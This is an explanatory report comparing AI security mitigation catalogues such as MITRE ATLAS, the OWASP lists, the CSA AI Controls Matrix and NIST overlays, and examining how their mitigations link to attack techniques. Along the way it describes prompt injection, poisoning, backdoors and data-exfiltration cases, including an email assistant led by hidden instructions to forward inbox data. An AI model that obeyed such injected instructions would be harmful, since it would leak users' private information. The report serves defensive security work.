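# Preventive mitigation catalogues for AI security: what they contain and how organisations use them

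## What a mitigation catalogue is

A mitigation catalogue is a published list of measures that organisations can take against attacks on their AI systems. One is part of ATLAS, a public knowledge base from MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the US government. A typical entry is "Verify AI Artifacts", which MITRE (2026) describes in one sentence as checking the cryptographic checksum of every AI artifact to make sure that no attacker has modified the file. Artifacts are the files that go into an AI system, such as models and datasets.

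A checksum is a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the string. A team that downloads a model computes the checksum of its copy, compares it with the one the publisher gave out, and refuses to load the file if the two differ. This matters because Pickle, a common format for storing models, can carry commands that the computer runs when it opens the file, and a model containing malware may still work normally. MITRE lists the checksum measure against five attack techniques, including supply-chain compromise, where the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from outside, and unsafe artifacts, which cause harm when the victim loads them.

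A malicious model file will still pass the check if the model was poisoned before the publisher computed the checksum, or if the attacker can replace both the file and the checksum on the download page. A digital signature helps in the second case, since the attacker would also need the publisher's private key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes signing models so that users can verify their origin and authenticity.

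### Terms

A mitigation is a measure that prevents an attack technique from succeeding or limits its effect. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the mitigations in ATLAS as security concepts and classes of technology, so each entry names a kind of measure, not a product. For example, a team that adopts "Verify AI Artifacts" still has to decide which checksum algorithm to use, where to keep the trusted values and who may override a failed check.

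A control objective states what a security measure must achieve, in a form that an auditor can check. For the checksum, it might require that no model enters production unless its checksum matches the value recorded when the model was approved. The auditor can then ask to see the records. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, writes numbered requirements of this sort for AI systems. For one of them, it lists the matching passages in ATLAS and in several lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. A table that matches the entries of one catalogue to those of another in this way is called a crosswalk.

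Preventive measures stop an attack before it succeeds, while detective measures reveal one that is under way or over. Checking a file before loading it is preventive. "AI Telemetry Logging", the ATLAS entry on recording a model's inputs and outputs, is mainly detective, but MITRE lists both as mitigations. The distinction is not always sharp. A team that recomputes the checksums of its deployed models every week is using the same kind of check to detect tampering. MITRE suggests that logging may deter attackers who want to stay unnoticed, which would make it slightly preventive.

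The vocabulary for attacks comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base on attacks against ordinary computer networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, an attacker who wants account passwords has the tactic of credential access and may use the technique of dumping credentials from the operating system. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, such as dumping credentials from one particular store. In ATLAS, supply-chain compromise is a technique under the tactic of initial access, and tampering with a model is one of its sub-techniques. A mitigation link is the catalogue's record that a given mitigation counters a given technique.

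ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), which announced the labels, uses "feasible" for a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" for one that has worked in a demonstration on a realistic system or in a red-team exercise, where friendly testers play the attacker, and "realized" for one that a real attacker has used in an incident. The label grades only the evidence for the attack, though a reader could easily assume it also grades the evidence for defences.

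### What attackers go after

An AI system has several parts besides the model, and an attacker may target any of them. The training data are the examples from which the model learned. The model weights are the numbers that training produced, and someone who steals a copy of them has, for most purposes, stolen the model. Many applications also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which the software fetches passages to add to the model's input. An AI agent is a model that calls tools and takes actions as well as answering, and its tools can be anything from a web search to a payment system. Agents may also have memory, such as saved preferences or summaries of past conversations, and anything an attacker plants there can carry over into later sessions. In its advice on red-teaming, MITRE adds many parts that are not specific to AI, including user permissions, software dependencies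 and the people who work with the system.

These parts are not always in separate files. GGUF, a format for distributing models, can store the template that builds the model's prompt in the same file as the weights. An attacker who edits the template can add hidden instructions to every conversation without changing the weights. A checksum of the whole file would detect the edit, but comparing only the weights would not. MITRE gave this attack its own entry only in July 2026.

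Five families of attack come up in nearly all of the catalogues.

- Evasion: the attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong. Examples are a printed pattern on a T-shirt that confuses an image classifier, or malware altered to slip past an AI-based virus scanner.
- Poisoning: the attacker manipulates the data from which a model learns, or the model itself. Large datasets often circulate as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and serve poisoned examples from it. The damage can include a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, and it can outlast the poisoned data.
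- Extraction: the attacker queries a model many times and trains a copy on its answers. Similar querying can reveal whether a given person's record was in the training data, though MITRE rates that as feasible and the copying of models as realized.
- Prompt injection: a language model reads some text as data but follows it as instructions. In the direct form the attacker types the text in as a user. In the indirect form the text arrives in a web page or document that the model processes in the course of its work.
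- Supply-chain compromise: the attacker tampers with hardware, data, software, models or agent tools before they reach the victim. In one real case a poisoned tool server for AI agents stole private user data.

The families overlap. A poisoned dataset that the victim downloads from a public site is both poisoning and supply-chain compromise, and an attacker can plant a prompt injection in a tool's description. This is one reason why a single mitigation may have links to several techniques, and why the number of links is a poor guide to how many separate dangers the mitigation addresses.

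### Where the catalogues came from

Security teams had lists of controls long before they had AI systems to protect. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a large general catalogue of controls, which organisations can adapt to one kind of system with an overlay, a set of changes to the general text. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* combines NIST standards with ATLAS's account of attacks to help organisations select and assess controls when they add AI to a system.

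ATT&CK starts from what attackers do, whereas a general control list starts from what a well-defended organisation should have in place. It grew out of a MITRE research project in which one team imitated known attackers inside a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network and another team tried to spot them. The teams needed a common way to describe attackers' behaviour, and MITRE drew up the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013 (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The public release of May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

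Mitigations were long the less developed side of ATT&CK. Until July 2019, the part covering company networks described them only in free text. MITRE then made each mitigation a separate entry with its own links to techniques, the form ATLAS uses now. The number of mitigations has barely changed since. Strom and colleagues counted 41 for company networks in March 2020, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 44 for October 2026, alongside 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Because there are far fewer mitigations than techniques, each one has to be broad.

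The AI counterpart began on 22 October 2020, when Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from 11 other organisations, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) justified the matrix with a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which had no suitable tools for securing their machine-learning systems. The survey was small and Microsoft sells security products, but the gap was probably real. Microsoft and MITRE copied the layout of ATT&CK so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework. According to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, the matrix became ATLAS with its second version in spring 2021.

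MITRE's data file dates the ATLAS collection to 23 October 2020 and its oldest mitigations to 12 April 2023, so for about two and a half years ATLAS was mainly a description of attacks. Colter and colleagues reported new mitigations for generative models in 2024, and the first mitigations specifically for agents are dated late 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) argues that traditional security models remain essential but miss some of the attack paths that AI opens. It also reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so a company's copy of the list can be out of date within weeks.

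### Coverage, efficacy and outcome

Someone who says that a catalogue "addresses" an attack may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

A catalogue covers an attack when it lists a measure against that attack. MITRE's catalogue, for example, covers unsafe AI artifacts because it lists "Verify AI Artifacts" against that technique. Anyone can confirm the listing in the file, but MITRE supports it with only one sentence of reasoning and no test result.

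The word is also used more loosely for what a particular organisation has in place, and Strom and colleagues warn that in this sense it may mean little. One of their examples is ipconfig.exe, a Windows program that displays a computer's network settings. Attackers run it to learn where they are in a network. A company that records every use of the program might mark the technique as covered, yet an attacker can get the same details from a different command. Strom and colleagues consider full coverage of ATT&CK unrealistic and do not think that filling out a checklist finishes the job. The same caution surely applies to ATLAS, which borrows ATT&CK's structure.

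Efficacy means the measure stops the attack in a test. A team could tamper with a hundred model files, try to load each one through its normal process, and count how many load. If the process rejects all hundred, the team has good evidence that the check works against tampering after publication, but no evidence about models that were already harmful when published.

How much a test shows about a mitigation depends on how hard the tester tries to defeat it. A guardrail, which is a filter or check outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions, might block every prompt injection on a public list and still fail against someone who spends an afternoon rewording them. An adaptive attack is a test attack designed with knowledge of the defence, and a measure that withstands one deserves more trust than a measure tested only against old examples. MITRE asks for this kind of test in its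 entry on cleaning up inputs before a predictive model sees them. Work on detection has moved in the same direction. An article in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* presents a method for measuring how deep and effective an organisation's detection is, because this doesn't appear on a heatmap, which is the ATT&CK matrix with the covered techniques coloured in.

Outcome means that organisations that adopt the measure have fewer incidents. An example would be a finding that, over two years, companies that verified their model files had fewer break-ins through malicious models than similar companies that did not. A measure can do well in every test and still not reduce incidents, because attackers may seldom use the route it closes or may switch to another, or staff may skip the check when a deadline is near. Incident counts can also rise when security improves, because a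 company that starts logging its models' activity will probably discover attacks it used to miss.

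## Choosing a catalogue: what the main ones contain

At least seven AI security catalogues are free to download. Some, like ATLAS, are organised around attacks or risks, and others around requirements. An entry may be a sentence of advice, a numbered requirement or several pages about a single risk, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how thorough a catalogue is. ATLAS has 37 mitigations and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives, but many of the 247 deal with ordinary cloud computing, and a single ATLAS entry can run to several hundred words.

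### Catalogues that start from attacks and risks

Of the main catalogues, ATLAS follows attackers' behaviour most closely. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics and 37 mitigations. MITRE added two of the mitigations in that release, one on red-teaming and one on limiting the computing power, time and money an AI request can use. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies in an earlier version, which had 35 mitigations.

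Eleven of the 37 mitigations date from 29 October 2025 or later, and eight of those deal with AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter credit 16 companies, five of them banks, with helping on the latest round of additions, which included more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques but only about ten new mitigations.

Every mitigation in ATLAS has a description, the lifecycle phases in which it applies, and one or more categories: policy, technical measures specific to AI, and ordinary technical security. The categories help organisations divide up the work. For example, MITRE files agent permissions under ordinary security, so the people who already manage staff accounts can probably manage them too. However, no field separates preventive from detective measures, and no entry defines what counts as passing, so an auditor checking a company against ATLAS would have to write the tests first.

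OWASP's Top 10 lists are much shorter. Each entry is a risk, with an explanation, example attacks and suggested mitigations. The current list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) came out on 3 August 2026, and OWASP (2026) addresses it to developers, architects and security teams. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
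2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, where the software can do more than its job requires
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, where requests use up computing resources without limit
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the numerical index that a retrieval store uses to find documents
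10. Improper output handling

OWASP based its ranking on the opinions of hundreds of AI security experts and on research into thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the list on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. This may well be true, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if victims seldom noticed it.

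Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's list. In the announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says expert judgement and the data match most clearly on this risk. A company that has just given its chatbot access to tools should probably start with it.

The companion list for agents, published in December 2025, links its entries to real cases such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused an AI assistant to leak data (OWASP, 2025). According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the entry "Identity and Privilege Abuse" covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials. The two lists overlap a good deal, since an injected prompt does more damage when the model can act on it.

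OWASP's *AI Security Overview* recommends the LLM list for quick awareness and sends readers who want the full range of threats to the AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project with over 300 pages and more than 170 authors. The Exchange covers every kind of AI, including older rule-based systems that the LLM list leaves out. A reader answers questions about the system, gets a list of the threats that apply, and follows each one to its controls. The Exchange also has a "periodic table" that lists the controls for every threat. On the Exchange's *General controls* page, each control has a short label, a category, a permanent link, a description and an objective.

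Anyone may copy the Exchange without asking or giving credit. Its editors update it continuously, which helps accuracy but complicates audits, because the text a company followed in March may have changed by June. A company that relies on the Exchange should save a dated copy, which OWASP offers as a PDF. For audits, OWASP instead recommends its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a checklist of technical requirements with three levels of strictness.

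The *AI Governance Framework* (2026) is a catalogue for banks that comes from the members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS). It reached version 3 on 26 October 2026. It pairs risks with mitigations and sorts the risks into three groups: operational (11 risks), security and regulatory. Each risk has a number, such as RI-04 for invented or inaccurate output, and readers can search, filter and group the entries on the website.

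Many of the FINOS risks involve no attacker, such as a chatbot inventing a transaction on a customer's account, or a supplier changing its model without telling the bank, so that the bank's earlier tests no longer apply. Others can be accidents or attacks. For example, "denial of wallet", a sudden jump in the cost of using a model, can come from an attacker's expensive queries or from the bank's own badly written script. This breadth is useful to a bank, which has to manage all of these risks, but a security team will have to sort out which entries concern attacks. FINOS also maps its entries to the EU AI Act, the NIST and OWASP documents, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

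### Catalogues that start from requirements

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, created the AI Controls Matrix by extending its existing list of cloud controls to AI. The first version, in July 2025, had 243 control objectives. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) puts the current number at 247, in 18 domains such as data security and identity management. Only one domain, model security, is entirely new compared with the cloud list. Its 13 controls cover topics such as model poisoning and the protection of model weights.

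The CSA classifies every control objective on five dimensions, which Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, sets out:

- Type: whether the control is specific to AI, specific to cloud computing, or relevant to both.
- Ownership: which company is responsible for it, from the cloud provider and the model provider to the firm that builds the application.
- Architecture: which layer it protects, out of physical equipment, network, computing, storage, application and data.
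- Lifecycle: the stage at which it applies, from preparation to retirement.
- Threat category: which of nine dangers it addresses, such as data poisoning, model theft or insecure plug-ins.

Ownership is probably the most useful of the five. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model can filter for the controls that fall to application providers and see which ones it must get from its suppliers. The threat categories are much coarser than the techniques in ATLAS. For example, prompt injection has a control in the matrix but no threat category of its own. The matrix is much easier to audit against than ATLAS because it comes with auditor guidelines and a questionnaire.

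The main European document is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which the standards body ETSI published in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security and on guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies. An earlier version from April 2025 had 13 principles, divided into 72 "trackable" principles across five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). ETSI wrote it for the whole supply chain, including developers, vendors, integrators and operators. The April text was 15 pages, short enough for a small company to read in an afternoon.

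The Estonian standards body's listing, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), shows the European standard EN 304 223 as valid from 31 December 2025, with "None" under directives or regulations. A company that follows the standard therefore can't assume that it has met the security duties in the EU AI Act. A different standard, prEN 18282, is being prepared to cover those duties, and OWASP contributed 70 pages to it from the AI Exchange.

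### NIST's unfinished overlays

Many organisations, especially those that work with the US government, already use SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. For them the most convenient AI catalogue would be an overlay on it. NIST has been preparing a series of these since 2025. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that SP 800-53 already gives a common basis for managing risk to AI systems, much as it does for other software. The project has five use cases:

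- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a system that scores loan applications
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST issued a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay on 8 January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first two drafts, on the general method and on predictive AI, by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. It planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed nothing later than the January outline. The agent overlays are last in the planned order, so they probably won't be published soon.

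The page's title comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new term covers ordinary AI software, such as programs that sort job applications. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS. The five use cases did not change. Older documents keep their old names, so a full search for the overlays requires both.

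The January outline is still worth reading as a sample. NIST works through 11 controls and names 48 more as candidates. It assumes that the organisation already has the controls it recommends for moderate-impact systems. Six of the 11 are outside that set, so even a company that meets the assumption would have new work to do. NIST does not change the requirement in any of the 11. For vulnerability scanning, it suggests when to scan, for example after a significant change to a model. Otherwise it explains how an existing control applies to a model, a dataset or a training pipeline. It also lists the identifiers of relevant attacks from its own classification for each control, which ties the overlay to attacks more directly than a general list of controls.

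### The catalogues side by side

| Catalogue | Unit of entry | Size | Intended user | Tie to attacks | Use in an audit | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | Mitigation | 37 mitigations; about 170 techniques | Threat analysts and security teams | Links to individual techniques | Poor: no pass marks | Monthly |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | Risk with mitigations | 10 risks | Developers, architects, security teams | Example attacks; mapping to ATLAS | Poor: for awareness | New editions in 2025 and 2026 |
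| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 | Risk with mitigations | 10 risks | Teams that build or run agents | Real incidents | Poor: for awareness | First edition |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Threat or control | Over 300 pages | Security, privacy and engineering staff | List of controls for each threat | Indirect: AISVS is the audit checklist | Continuous |
| FINOS framework, version 3 | Risk or mitigation | 11 operational risks, plus security and regulatory ones | Financial institutions | Pairs of risks and mitigations | Fair: mappings to regulations | Version 3 in October 2026 |
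| CSA AI Controls Matrix, version 1.1 | Control objective | 247 objectives in 18 domains | Cloud, model and application providers, and their customers | Nine threat categories | Good: audit guidelines and questionnaire | July 2025 and July 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Principle with detailed provisions | 13 principles and 72 provisions in the April 2025 version | Developers, vendors, integrators, operators | Loose: follows the system's lifecycle | Good: trackable provisions | Two versions in 2025 |
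| NIST overlays | Adapted SP 800-53 control | 11 controls in outline, 48 candidates | Organisations that use SP 800-53 | Attack identifiers | Good, once final | No full draft yet; final versions planned for 2027 |

### Agent permissions in three catalogues

The differences between the catalogues are easier to see with a single example. Suppose an AI assistant summarises a person's incoming email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. This example comes from *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's LLM list.

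A developer could act on most of OWASP's advice for email assistants the same day. OWASP gives three reasons why an attacker who fools the assistant can do harm, and a remedy for each. The assistant has a function it doesn't need, so the developer should choose a plug-in that can only read mail. It has permissions it doesn't need, so it should log in with read-only access. It also acts without supervision, so the user should have to press "send" on anything it drafts. OWASP also recommends that the mail server or database enforce the limits, because a model that an attacker has fooled can't be relied on to enforce them. It lists logging and rate limits separately because they limit the damage but don't prevent the attack.

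MITRE splits the subject into three mitigations: one for agents that have more privileges than a normal user or that serve several users, one for agents that act for a single person, and one for tools that several agents share. All three call for least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task requires. For the single-person agent, MITRE adds that it should have no permission that its user lacks. This rule doesn't help in the email case, because the user is allowed to send mail. Only least privilege would stop the attack, and MITRE leaves readers to work out that an assistant that summarises email doesn't need to send any. MITRE's entry does cover the whole life of the agent, including removing its access when nobody needs it any more, which OWASP's doesn't mention.

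NIST starts from an existing control, AC-06, "Least Privilege", and extends it to "users, services, models, and pipelines". AI agents count as "non-human identities", like any other software with an account. NIST suggests that organisations consider giving a separate identity to each training pipeline, each service that runs models and each monitoring agent. If the email assistant had its own identity, investigators could tell its actions from its owner's. But NIST wrote this text for predictive AI and has no entry yet for an assistant that reads and sends mail. Because NIST only asks organisations to "consider" separate identities, an auditor would have to rely on the underlying control in SP 800-53 for an enforceable requirement.

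All three catalogues cover excessive permissions and give the same basic advice. None of the entries includes a test of how often that advice stops an attack. OWASP's entry is the most helpful for a team building an assistant. NIST's would suit an organisation that already reviews its accounts under SP 800-53 and has to add AI software to the review.

### Which catalogue suits which job

ATLAS is the natural choice for threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. Its techniques are specific enough to build an attack from, and its case studies give real examples. Using it takes some knowledge of security, so a team without a specialist may do better to start with the AI Exchange and its questions about the system. The Top 10 lists are good for briefing developers, but a team that has dealt with all ten risks on a list could still be vulnerable to an attack the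 list doesn't cover.

For an audit, the AI Controls Matrix is the strongest of the general catalogues. EN 304 223 is a shorter alternative, and OWASP's AISVS is more suitable for checking whether one application meets technical requirements. Organisations that already use SP 800-53 might reasonably wait for NIST's overlays before they adopt another set of controls, as long as they still secure their systems in the meantime. They can use the January outline as a guide, though NIST may change it.

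In procurement, the buyer usually can't inspect the supplier's systems and has to ask about them. Bregkou describes a 320-question questionnaire that accompanies the AI Controls Matrix, which companies can use to assess themselves or others can use to assess them. But OWASP points out in the AI Exchange that a customer using a hosted model is still responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring. The customer would be responsible for the email assistant's permission to send mail, for instance, even if the model's supplier had answered all 320 questions perfectly.

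A company that has to satisfy a regulator should start from the regulator's own text and then look for a catalogue that maps its measures to that text. For banks, that catalogue is likely to be the FINOS framework, whose examples include loan decisions and advice on money-laundering rules. For a company that sells in Europe, EN 304 223 is a sensible baseline for security, but ISO 42001 may matter more if customers ask for a certified management system. A compliance officer can use a mapping to see where to look, but it doesn't bind the regulator, who may decide that a measure falls short.

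### The cost of using several at once

Most large organisations will probably use more than one catalogue, because they have more than one of these jobs to do. Bregkou gives figures that help estimate the extra work. For each of its 247 control objectives, the CSA checked whether each of five other frameworks has a full match, a partial match or no match.

| Framework | Full match | Partial match | No match |
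|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk management framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Partial matches are likely to take the most work, because someone has to read both texts and decide what is still missing. With a full match, one piece of evidence may serve for both documents, and with no match there is nothing to compare. There are 435 partial matches across the five frameworks. At two an hour, a company would need more than five working weeks to review them, before putting any new measures in place.

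The figures are the CSA's judgements about its own product. They show only which of the CSA's objectives the EU AI Act lacks, whereas a company worried about the Act needs to know which of the Act's duties have no control in the matrix. Catteddu wrote in 2025 that reverse mappings would follow, but Bregkou's list of what comes with version 1.1 doesn't include any. A low number of matches isn't always a defect. Of the 104 objectives with no match in AIUC-1, 97 concern things like physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards by design.

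Mappings also go out of date. In the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list, LLM06 was excessive agency. In the 2026 edition, excessive agency is third and unbounded consumption is sixth, so a spreadsheet based on the 2025 edition that says only "LLM06" now points to the wrong risk. MITRE's mitigation on resource limits, added on 31 July 2026, cites unbounded consumption as LLM10:2025. OWASP published the edition that moved it three days later, but MITRE's reference is still unambiguous because it includes the year.

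OWASP is trying to reduce the work of matching entries across catalogues with its own crosswalk, announced in September 2026, and with OpenCRE, a service that links requirements across many standards. These will save some searching, but somebody still has to read the entries. Most organisations will probably do the least work if they keep their records against one auditable catalogue, look up attacks in ATLAS, and consult the others only when a customer or regulator asks. Each code borrowed from another catalogue should have that catalogue's edition written next to it.

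## Reading an entry and its links to attack techniques

A team that looks up an attack in ATLAS finds a list of mitigations, each with a short explanation of how it helps. People can easily infer too much from these explanations, especially when a company counts them to show how well it has covered an attack.

MITRE distributes ATLAS as a single file in YAML, a plain-text format that people and programs can read. The July 2026 release is numbered 2026.07.

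### One entry, field by field

The mitigation "Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate" is a good example because MITRE describes its weaknesses as well as its purpose.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.M0004 |
| Description | Limit requests by user, key or device; combine short-term limits with longer-term quotas; watch for attackers who spread their requests over many accounts |
| Lifecycle phases | Business and data understanding; deployment; monitoring and maintenance |
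| Category | Technical – Cyber |
| Created | 12 April 2023 |
| Last modified | 31 July 2026 |
| Links to techniques | 16 |

The description contains most of the practical advice. MITRE warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need only a few requests or attacks developed on an offline copy of the model. It doesn't suggest a specific limit, so the team has to decide how many requests per hour to allow.

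The six lifecycle phases, from business and data understanding to monitoring and maintenance, show when the work should be done. Work on query limits starts in the first phase, presumably because a team has to know what normal use looks like before it can set a limit.

Of the 37 mitigations, 17 are technical measures specific to AI, 12 are ordinary technical security measures and seven are policy measures. The remaining one, red-teaming, is in all three categories. MITRE puts some mitigations in surprising categories. It classes requiring users to log in to a production model as policy, and using several independent cameras or radars as ordinary technical security. A manager who assigns work by category should therefore read the entries first.

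The dates help a team tell whether its saved copy is stale. On 31 July 2026 alone, MITRE revised 17 existing mitigations. But the dates aren't completely reliable. The entry on model alignment (training a model to follow human goals and rules) gives July 2025 as its last revision but cites papers from 2026.

### How the file fits together

Each link is a separate record in the file, with a source, a target, a type and usually a short explanation. A "mitigates" link runs from a mitigation to a technique. Other types connect a technique to the attacker's goal, a sub-technique to its parent, and a case study to the techniques the attacker used. Case studies also list the steps in order, so a reader can follow an attack from the first search for information to the final damage.

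MITRE's release notes for version 5.0.0, from September 2025, give the size of the file ten months earlier.

| | September 2025 | July 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 | 7% |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 | 53% |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 | 67% |
| Mitigations | 26 | 37 | 42% |
| Case studies | 33 | 68 | 106% |

MITRE's list of attack techniques has grown faster than its list of mitigations. This isn't necessarily a problem, since one broad mitigation can help against many new techniques, but MITRE has to update existing mitigation entries with links to those techniques.

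Mitigations are added in batches. In the file, 19 are dated 12 April 2023, one January 2024, six March 2025, six 29 October 2025, three November 2025 and two July 2026. A company that last reviewed its list in the summer of 2025 would have missed every entry on agents' permissions, human approval and memory.

### What a link asserts

The July 2026 release has 338 links from mitigations to techniques or sub-techniques. One connects query limits to model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. MITRE reasons that limiting queries over a given period controls how much an attacker can learn.

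In one ATLAS case study, Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its Claude models, an average of fewer than 700 queries per account. A per-account query limit generous enough for ordinary customers might not have stopped the campaign, depending on how long the campaign lasted. The link between the mitigation and the technique doesn't help a team judge this, because it includes no estimate of how much a given limit slows the attacker down.

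The same is true of the other links. They have no fields for the size of the effect, cost, comparison with other mitigations, or references. A few descriptions do discuss cost. For example, MITRE acknowledges that requiring human approval for an agent's actions adds overhead, and suggests asking for more approval when the consequences are more serious. Five of the 37 mitigations cite outside sources, mostly guides and product documentation, but a reader usually can't tell whether a link rests on an experiment or on somebody's reasoning.

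A link is best read as an expert's opinion that a measure is relevant to an attack, and these opinions vary a good deal in strength. MITRE writes that code signing "provides a guarantee" that nobody has altered a model since it was signed, but that logging "can help identify" unsafe prompts. Some explanations only describe the danger. For example, MITRE links limits on releasing models and data to the poisoning of training data, but writes only that published datasets can be a target.

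Three other features of the links can mislead a reader who only counts them.

First, some links are repetitive. MITRE links model hardening, which means training a model to withstand manipulated inputs, to the technique of crafting such inputs and to all five of its sub-techniques. All six links have the same explanation, so a single judgement adds six to the total number of links.

Second, a link's explanation may describe a different measure from the entry. "Verify AI Artifacts" specifies checksums, but the explanations of its five links describe signature checks. A team that uses checksums might believe it has the stronger protection of signatures.

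Third, a link may depend on another organisation applying the mitigation. Seven links concern attackers who publish poisoned datasets, models or tools, and all seven rely on the site that hosts the files to check them. A company that scans its own downloads has adopted "Vulnerability Scanning", but its scans don't stop attackers from publishing poisoned models.

The totals also include measures that don't themselves stop attacks. Logging, which mainly helps detect attacks, has 18 links, more than all but four other mitigations. Red-teaming has 33, the most of any entry, although it only finds weaknesses that other measures then have to fix. Unlike ATLAS, ATT&CK separates detection from mitigation. In its October 2026 release, MITRE counts 703 detection strategies for company networks, apart from the 44 mitigations.

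### Techniques with many links and with none

The misuse of an agent's tools has 12 linked mitigations, more than any other technique:

- guardrails
- written guidelines for the model
- model alignment
- logging
- permissions for privileged agents
- permissions for single-user agents
- permissions for shared tools
- human approval
- limits on tool use once untrusted data has come in
- separation of the agent's components
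- validation of inputs and outputs
- red-teaming

Excluding logging and red-teaming leaves ten mitigations. They overlap, since three are about permissions, and a team could adopt several of them and still leave the agent with a tool it doesn't need.

MITRE links seven mitigations to prompt injection but only three (logging, validation and red-teaming) to its sub-technique, indirect injection. It links guardrails only to the parent technique, so a reader who looks up only the sub-technique will miss them, even though guardrails can inspect retrieved documents. The file has no field showing whether a link to a parent technique also applies to its sub-techniques, so it is safest to look up both.

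At the other extreme, no entry links to the technique of stealing data through the way an application displays a model's answer. In one MITRE case study, hidden instructions on a website made ChatGPT's answer include an image whose web address contained the text of the user's conversation. When the application fetched the image, it sent the conversation to the attacker.

Defences against this exist. Google's Bard chatbot could load content only from certain sites, but a researcher got around this rule by hosting the attack on a domain that Google owned. Google then fixed the problem, and MITRE thinks it may have done so by filtering data out of web addresses. MITRE's entry on guardrails also recommends scanning a model's answers for sensitive data. The empty list means only that nobody has recorded a link.

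Of the 101 techniques, 28 have no linked mitigation, even counting links to their sub-techniques. Six of the 28 are preparatory steps, such as renting servers, which the victim can hardly prevent. The largest group among the 28 consists of eight of the 15 techniques for avoiding detection or getting past defences.

One of those eight is the "rug pull", in which an attacker publishes a harmless tool, waits until people trust it, and then releases a malicious version. In 2025 somebody published a tool for AI agents under the name of Postmark, an email service. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, a new version began sending the attacker a copy of every email. Checksums and signatures would probably not have helped, because the attacker was the publisher. A reader could still take ideas from the mitigations linked to the broader technique of supply-chain compromise.

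Three more techniques are linked only to logging or red-teaming, so at least 31 of the 101 have no linked measure that would itself stop the attack. This count shows gaps in the catalogue but doesn't measure risk, because some of these techniques are rare and ordinary security measures outside ATLAS may deal with others.

### Where observed attacks enter the catalogue

The maturity labels are one of the two places where ATLAS records evidence from outside MITRE. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) announced a filter that shows only techniques with a chosen label, to help users decide which threats to deal with first. Someone with little time might reasonably begin with the "realized" techniques, which real attackers have used.

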